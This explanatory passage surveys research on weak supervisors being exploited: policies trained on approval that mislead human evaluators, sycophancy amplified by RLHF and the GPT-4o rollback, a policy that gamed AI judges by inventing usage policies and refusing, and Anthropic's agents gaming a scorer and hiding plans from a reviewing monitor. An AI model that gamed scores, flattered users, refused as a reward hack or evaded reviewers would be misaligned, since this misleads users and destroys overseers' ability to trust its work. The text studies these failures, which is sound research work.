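The medical experiments show that a list of criteria can mislead even when the judge applies it well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a policy trained with the stronger verifier against the same model before training. When the panel used the lists of criteria, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same panel judged overall quality without the lists, it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the lists went to things an answer should contain, and only about 9% to mistakes it should avoid.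 Using a better verifier can't correct for criteria that are missing from the lists.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a stranger result. The researchers treated GPT-OSS-120B's judgments as the truth and trained smaller judges to agree with them. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason, they saw the familiar pattern, in which the judge's score rose and the true score eventually fell. The same policy trained against a 4-billion-parameter judge that did reason got very high scores from both its judge and GPT-OSS-120B. By both scores, a judge half the size of the policy appeared to have supervised it successfully.

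When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that the policy had learned to refuse the request on the grounds that it broke a usage policy, invent a usage policy that fit the request, and add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. This also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above much larger models such as Gemini 2.5. After seeing score-seeking outputs in preliminary runs, the researchers had already added a rule and formatting safeguards to the judge's prompt to prevent them.

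## Human raters: time-limited judgments and the 2025 sycophancy rollback

The invented usage policies in the last experiment fooled two AI judges, but Liu and colleagues recognized them as fake when they read the responses. That is mildly reassuring, because developers ultimately rely on human supervisors. But people who rate AI answers often have little time for each one, so a model trained on their approval could learn to make errors that they miss.

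### Answers that evaluators wrongly accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

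They trained the policies with three rewards, each meant to resemble human judgment:

- **Reading, specific reward:** a reward model learned from people's evaluations of answers and arguments in an earlier study.
- **Reading, general reward:** a reward model learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models.
- **Programming:** a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest benchmark tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own.

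The programming reward was a good stand-in for human judgment. Its correlation with the evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different evaluators' verdicts.

Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), far too long to read in that time. Ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Correct judgments earned them more money.

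| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the answers became more convincing but no more correct. With the specific reward, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

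The share of all answers that are wrong but accepted equals (approval + evaluators' error rate − correctness) / 2. With the general reward, correctness fell by 1.8 points, so this share rose by (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) / 2 = 9.3 points, almost the entire gain in approval. If correctness did not change in the programming task, the share rose by about 14 points, again the entire gain. If correctness also did not change with the specific reward, the share rose by 10.8 points. Approval rose by only 6.0 points, so evaluators must also have accepted fewer of the right answers.

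Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model's training, so the effect did not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators also did not put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The reading model had invented evidence before training too, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it looked authoritative. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, which the evaluator gave as a reason to agree. The model's arguments also became more consistent. Before training, it had sometimes started by defending one answer and finished by defending the other.

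The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and incorrect programs often passed all of them. In one example, the evaluator accepted a program that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The version from before training had passed 58.3%, but its mistake was easy to spot.

Wen and colleagues also trained the policies with a reward based on the correct answers. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and evaluators accepted few additional wrong answers. This suggests that flaws in the original reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, led evaluators to accept more wrong answers.

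### A problem with the reading experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the code cut the passages off after a few hundred tokens. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received only the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, without any of the passage.

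In these conditions the policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it. On questions with two options, the policy was about 52% accurate before training and 50% after, which is roughly chance, so training could improve only its arguments.

Chandna and colleagues reran the general-reward version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, and let the policy reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose.

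The original researchers replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check long sources. This is a fair point about supervision in general, but their own evaluators had the passage, and the paper did not mention that the policy mostly lacked it.

The critique reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people accepted the wrong answers still stands. The objection also applies less to the programming result, because the policy could see most problems in full. The code still cut off about a third of the prompts, and a limit on output length may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read.

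The reading experiment is therefore good evidence that training on approval makes a policy more persuasive when the policy doesn't know the answer and its judge can't check. It is weak evidence about the situation weak-to-strong training is meant for, in which the student knows more than the supervisor. A student that knows the right answer can also earn approval by giving it, and the student in the rerun did so.

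The study also has more ordinary limits. The policies were small by today's standards, there were only ten programmers, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the evaluators' skill or ask them for more detail than a verdict of right or wrong. More skilled evaluators would probably catch more errors, and a more capable policy might make errors that are harder to catch.

### Flattery in the preference data

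Raters can also misjudge an answer because it is pleasant to read. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It is a useful error to trace through training because researchers have measured it in raters' choices, reward models and finished policies.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first tested five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it. They also often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

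To see whether human raters encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset that Anthropic collected to train helpful assistants. GPT-4 labeled how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A simple statistical model using these labels correctly predicted the raters' choices 71.3% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

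Agreeing with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters chose. The effect was small, because no single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favored truthful responses.

Small as it is, a bias like this can matter a lot after optimization. Suppose that raters choose the response that agrees with the user 56% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equally good. A reward model that copies this bias exactly gives the agreeing response a score 0.24 higher, because ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. Now suppose that the policy initially agrees with a user's false belief in 10% of its responses. In the idealized version of reinforcement learning described earlier, which multiplies each response's probability by e^(strength × score), the policy changes as follows:

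| Strength of optimization | Responses that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 27% |
| 10 | 55% |
| 20 | 93% |

The policy ends up flattering users almost every time, even though raters prefer flattery only 56–44 and the reward model reproduces that preference without exaggerating it.

### When harder optimization reduces flattery

The example assumes that the two responses are equally good in every other way. In practice, a response that corrects the user also earns credit for being true, which may outweigh the credit the other response earns for agreeing. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that light optimization makes agreement more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average reward is lower.

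Light optimization against a reward model can make agreement rarer even if raters prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the flattery is absurd. They prefer agreement 54% of the time overall, but the reward model works with log-odds, which average −0.09 here, so agreeing responses score lower on average. Heavier optimization can reverse the effect, because a few flattering responses with very high scores can then dominate.

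Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement or correction when a user has suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. Agreement had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. As *n* grew, best-of-*n* sampling made the policy more sycophantic on these questions and less sycophantic on the others.

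This would explain why Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized harder. They used the reward model from Claude 2's training, which had learned partly from the comparisons they had analyzed:

- With best-of-*n* sampling, up to 32 responses, the policy deferred less to users' suggested answers. It also repeated fewer of their mistakes about who wrote a poem.
- During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, flattering feedback increased, and so did repeated mistakes about poems.
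- With an older model and a different reward model, flattering feedback and deference to suggested answers increased, while mistakes about poems showed no clear trend.

The Claude 2 reward model made one kind of sycophancy rarer under one optimization method and more common under another. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the details of the optimization. When they added a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation the reward model scored, best-of-*n* sampling consistently gave less sycophantic responses than with the original, so some of the sycophancy left by the original was avoidable.

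The hardest test in "Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 common misconceptions. A model wrote persuasive responses that agreed with the user, and the reward model preferred these to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but on the most difficult misconceptions it chose the response that agreed with the user 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

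Sharma and colleagues then took 4,096 responses from a model instructed to flatter and kept the one with the highest score. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response still agreed with the user about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%.

Sycophancy can also come from sources other than optimization against raters' preferences. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Yao and colleagues who tested reverse KL) tested 13 versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. Every base model already gave more weight to a claim in the prompt when it came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable stranger. Models probably learn this from human writing, which would fit the suspicion that they pick up human habits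 easily.

Base models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason, but every version with further training gave in more often than its base model. In the Tülu 3 family, the model gave in most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced this tendency. In the OLMo 2 family, each training stage increased it. Fine-tuning on example responses, which is closer to copying than to exploitation, can therefore introduce the habit before any reward model is involved.

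Yao and colleagues also point out that how often a model changes its answer can be a misleading measure of sycophancy. A model changes its answer only if the user's claim moves it by more than its lead, which is how strongly it preferred its own answer. Suppose a base model has a lead of 1 and a claim moves it by 1.5, so it changes its answer. If further training raises the lead to 4 and the claim's effect to 2.5, the model keeps its answer and looks less sycophantic, although the claim now influences it more. The larger lead would also make the model less likely to change a wrong answer when a user corrects it.

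Earlier studies found that sycophancy tends to grow with model size. Yao and colleagues saw similar patterns in models of up to 72 billion parameters, and found that size made little difference to how firmly base models held their answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into the problem in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more flattering. In an example from Lambert, a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the model called this "incredibly powerful". By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

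OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which came out within days, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account published on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reported that the model had also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

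In its longer account, OpenAI explains that it combines several reward signals in training and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

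Changes that are harmless separately can easily do this. Suppose that the main signal gives a flattering response 0.3 less than an honest one, and user ratings give it 0.5 more. These numbers are invented:

| Weight on user ratings | Reward for flattery compared with honesty |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 |
| 20% (one change) | −0.14 |
| 40% (two changes) | +0.02 |

Either change alone still leaves flattery at a disadvantage. With both, flattery has a small advantage, which optimization can then amplify.

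Users are likely to overrate flattery for two reasons. They click thumbs-up right away, before finding out whether the advice was any good. They are also rating praise of their own beliefs, whereas the crowd workers in the misconceptions test judged responses to someone else's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because raters who share a misconception tend to favor answers that confirm it. They haven't tested this, but ChatGPT's ratings do come from the people who wrote the prompts.

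OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update:

- Its standard tests of the model's abilities and behavior generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy.

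OpenAI released the update because users in a trial responded well to it, and later called the release the wrong decision. The trial was bound to be a poor check, because it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up ratings that the new reward signal was based on. If users overrate flattery, that error raises the model's score in both training and the trial. Only the testers judged the model by a different standard.

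Afterward, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and block releases over behavior problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to let volunteers try the model first. Its first account of the rollback had promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily when using their feedback. That is a sensible correction, but long-term satisfaction is still a proxy, and people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

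Both accounts are a company's description of its own mistake. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison that removed only the user ratings, so it isn't possible to say how much of the flattery came from those ratings.

Shapira and colleagues propose the more direct remedy of subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a user's false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing sycophancy. In the example of the 56–44 preference, it is 0.24, exactly the advantage that agreement had. The calculation requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, and a policy could learn to exploit the detector's errors too. They have not yet tried the minimal penalty in training.

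### Does the model know what fools people?

These cases are good evidence that human approval can diverge from correctness, and that training on approval can widen the gap. It is harder to tell whether a model represents its raters' weaknesses, as the human simulator would, and harder still to tell whether it intends to use them.

The vocabulary makes this easy to overlook. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, note that the word "sycophancy" historically implied calculated insincerity for personal gain, which assumes a motive. They also found that sycophancy research does not test how people perceive the responses. Wen and colleagues call the effect they found "unintended sophistry", but "unintended" means only that the developers did not intend it.

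On the programming task, the model's incorrect programs passed unseen tests that evaluators wrote later. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict those tests. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require the model to know that evaluators exist, is that the reward required programs to pass the two simplest tests. Evaluators also mostly write simple tests, so a program that handles easy inputs will tend to pass both sets of tests.

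Wen and colleagues tested a probe that reads a model's internal activations. It had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but on the policy trained with RLHF it did about as well as guessing. This doesn't prove that the policy had no internal record of its errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) argues that a result near chance means the probe failed to carry over from one task to another, and that the model could still represent its errors in some other way.

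A better test would adapt the two-reviewer experiment suggested earlier. Researchers could tell the programming policy that its next evaluator always tries very large inputs, then check whether its mistakes change.

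## Anthropic's 2026 automated researchers: correcting a weak teacher and exploiting the scorer

A penalty on flattery corrects a bias that somebody has already identified. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen and colleagues, describes the April 2026 Anthropic project mentioned earlier, in which AI agents looked for ways to correct a weak teacher without being told which mistakes it made. (This is a different study from the one on human evaluators.) Their best method recovered almost the whole performance gap. The agents also found ways to raise their score that had nothing to do with learning from a weak teacher.

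### Nine agents and one score

The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with its own isolated workspace. They could train models, read each other's findings on a shared forum and copy each other's code. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with 4 billion. The main task was to pick the better of two chat replies. Some test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions and some from different ones.

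Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from the agents' workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a server that held the answers and returned a PGR. Submissions were unlimited.

Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents had many more attempts, so the two efforts were not equal.

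Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Anthropic reports that without these suggestions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and their best PGR was a little under three times the researchers' 0.23.

Wen and colleagues do not name the method that scored 0.97, but they describe five others:

| Method | PGR | Main evidence that a weak label is right |
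|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | It matches a signal in the strong model's activations |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | An estimate of the teacher's error rates, combined with the strong model's preference |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | The strong model's features predict it, and similar examples have the same label |
| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | The teacher is confident |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | The student's loss on the example falls during training |

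The first method starts with contrast-consistent search, which can settle on any prominent feature. The search doesn't show which end of that feature means "better", so the method chooses the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels. After some ordinary training, it adjusts the student by trial and error, favoring changes that make its answers more confident and keep them consistent when the two replies swap places. A student that always preferred the longer reply could also meet both criteria. The high score therefore suggests that the most prominent feature in these chat questions closely tracked which reply was better, which may not be true elsewhere.

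Overlap Density has a similar weakness. It should remove labels that are wrong for no visible reason. But if the teacher overrates long replies and the strong model's features capture length, similar examples will share the error and their wrong labels will look trustworthy.

### Modeling the teacher's errors

EM Posterior is the most relevant method here because it estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong. The idea is an old one in statistics. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) describes how to train a cancer detector on the opinions of several radiologists, without biopsy results to show who was right. Its algorithm, a form of expectation-maximization (EM), guesses the true labels, uses the guesses to estimate how often each radiologist is right, and uses those estimates to improve the guesses, repeating until they stop changing much.

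Raykar and colleagues assumed that a radiologist's error rates are the same for every image. They admitted that this isn't entirely true, since some radiologists are better at spotting certain kinds of lesion. EM Posterior drops the assumption and lets the teacher's error rates vary from one pair of replies to the next:

1. Ask the strong model, before any training, which reply is better. Use several prompts and show the replies in both orders.
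2. Describe each pair by four features: the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Use the features to estimate how often the teacher would choose reply A if A were better, and how often if B were better. The method picks the estimates that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine these rates with the strong model's preference to get a corrected label, which is a probability.
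5. Train the student on the corrected labels.
6. Estimate the teacher's error rates again with the help of the trained student's predictions, and recompute the labels. The method does two rounds of this.

Step 4 is Bayes' rule. If the teacher has chosen A, then

chance that A is better = *a* × *p* / (*a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the strong model's own probability that A is better, *a* is how often the teacher chooses A when A is better, and *b* is how often it chooses A when B is better.

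Consider a teacher that overrates long replies. It has chosen A, but the strong model gives A only a 30% chance of being better. The error rates are invented:

| Length of A compared with B | *a* | *b* | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the same | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| Much longer | 95% | 70% | 37% |
| Much shorter | 30% | 5% | 72% |

The teacher chose A in all three rows. When the replies are about equally long, that label outweighs the strong model's evidence against A. When A is much longer, the teacher would probably have chosen it regardless of quality, so the label is weak evidence and the method changes it to B. When A is much shorter, the teacher has chosen against its bias toward longer replies, so its label is stronger evidence than usual.

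Predictable errors are the most harmful kind in plain fine-tuning, but a model of the teacher's errors can use their pattern to find the wrong labels. Suppose a teacher is right on 80% of pairs and always wrong on the other 20%, which share some recognizable feature. A perfect error model would reverse the labels on those pairs, making every label correct. If the teacher's mistakes were random, no feature would show which labels to reverse.

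Unlike the auxiliary confidence loss, EM Posterior adjusts the weight of the strong model's answer on each question according to how likely the teacher is to be wrong.

The agents' version would probably not handle the long-reply bias as neatly as the table does. It can learn that the teacher is unreliable when its confidence is low, but length is not one of the method's four features, so it can detect a length bias only if the bias also shows up in those features. The fourth feature also depends on the label whose probability the method is trying to estimate, so the fitted rates are not strictly error rates.

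### Where the error rates come from

EM Posterior has no access to correct answers, and the teacher's labels alone cannot reveal its error rates. Suppose the teacher chooses A in 60% of a group of pairs. A may be better in exactly those pairs, in which case the teacher is always right. Or A may be better in half of the pairs, with the teacher choosing it in 80% of that half and 40% of the other. The labels look the same either way. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) gives the general result that error rates that vary from item to item cannot be recovered without an additional assumption.

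EM Posterior in effect assumes that the strong model's preference is a reasonable guide to the truth. For example, among 200 pairs in which A is much longer, the strong model might be nearly sure that A is better in 100 and that B is better in the other 100. If the teacher chooses A in 95 of the first group and 70 of the second, the method estimates that it chooses A 95% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better, as in the table. The method can then apply these rates to similar pairs where the strong model is less sure.

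The method fails when the two models share a bias. If the strong model also overrates long replies, it may give A a near-certain chance of being better in the same 165 pairs where the teacher chose A. The teacher then appears to make no errors, so the method corrects none. Repeating the steps won't help, because Li and Cai's limit on unlabeled data applies here too. They also show that, in their linear setting, one assumption about how the supervisors' errors are related reduces the choice between supervisors to a single unknown number, which could be estimated from a few correct labels.

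The trust network of Uzunoğlu and colleagues gets its outside information from correct answers on a related benchmark, so it can learn to recognize some mistakes that the strong model would also make. It discards labels without correcting any, but that can be enough. On competition math, only 69% of the labels it kept were right, yet students trained on them gained more than 90% of the improvement that correct answers gave. Students trained on randomly chosen labels gained between 72% and 84%.

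### Math, code and a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods from the chat task to two new tasks, judging whether math solutions were correct and judging whether code was correct. They could adjust settings such as the learning rate but not the methods themselves.

| | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | 0.75 | Made matters worse |

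The best method reached 0.47 on code, still about double what the researchers had achieved by hand. As mentioned earlier, the second method failed on code because it relied on the strong model's untrained answers. EM Posterior also depends on those answers.

Anthropic then tried EM Posterior on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. (Anthropic's announcement says that this trial used the agents' most effective method, but the technical account identifies it as EM Posterior.)

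Wen and colleagues blame the strong model's preferences, which were too weak to correct many labels. Under the formula, if the strong model gives A a 50% chance in the second row of the table, the corrected probability is 58% instead of 37%, and the teacher's label stands. When the strong model has no preference, the method never overturns a teacher that does better than chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out what the model knew, since they asked only for a one-word choice between A and B. They did not try letting it reason first.

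### How the agents gamed the score

The agents also raised their PGR by unintended means, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted:

- **Patterns in the datasets.** In the math task, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so one agent ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose the most common answer. In the coding task, agents worked out which solutions came from the same AI model and which of those groups tended to be right.
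- **Checking the code directly.** Agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge against tests, which bypassed both the teacher and the student.
- **Repeated submissions.** Agents trained the same method with many random starting points and kept whichever version scored best. In an extreme case, the winner then trained the next generation of models.
- **Leaked answers.** The server's scores revealed information about individual correct answers, and agents used this on the few questions they were least sure about.

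Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified these entries. It had also chosen the chat task for the main experiment because that task was harder to game. But unlimited submissions still made the test set more like a practice set, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. If a method's PGR varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 runs will on average score about 0.09 too high. The 0.94 on math is useful evidence because the agents had not developed the method on that task.

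The agents exploited the evaluation, which held the correct answers. The weak teacher had no part in scoring them, so they gained nothing by producing answers it would mistakenly like. The server generally scored predictions correctly, and an agent that ran the code often did have the right answer. The error was treating a high score as proof of a good training method.

The experiment therefore resembles the exploitation of a weak supervisor but is not an instance of it. In both cases, a search for high scores finds whatever raises them, as when a policy trains against an imperfect reward model. But a more accurate judge would not have solved the problem here, because the agents could score well with correct predictions that came from the wrong source. Testing on different data did not reliably expose the dataset patterns either, since the patterns held there too. Limiting submissions helped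 only when the cap was very tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

### A second experiment with tighter scoring

Anthropic changed the scoring in a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. The researchers kept one benchmark for each behavior secret, and a second AI model read the agents' code before any training run.

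A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping chance would raise its score. In others, agents built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, or they disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The best methods beat the untrained models on all ten secret benchmarks.

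These results are encouraging, but the tasks and agents differed from those in the first experiment, so the new scoring may not fully explain the low rate of cheating. The rate also includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the model's attempts still tend to show up in its written reasoning, but warns that this may not be true of future models.

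Both experiments had a score that researchers could protect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much alignment research has no such score. Somebody must judge, for example, whether safety tests indicate how a model will behave once deployed, and they expect human judgment on such questions to be systematically flawed. Agents trained to win approval for such work would tend to make the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch. The reviewers would then be the weak supervisors whose errors the agents exploit directly.
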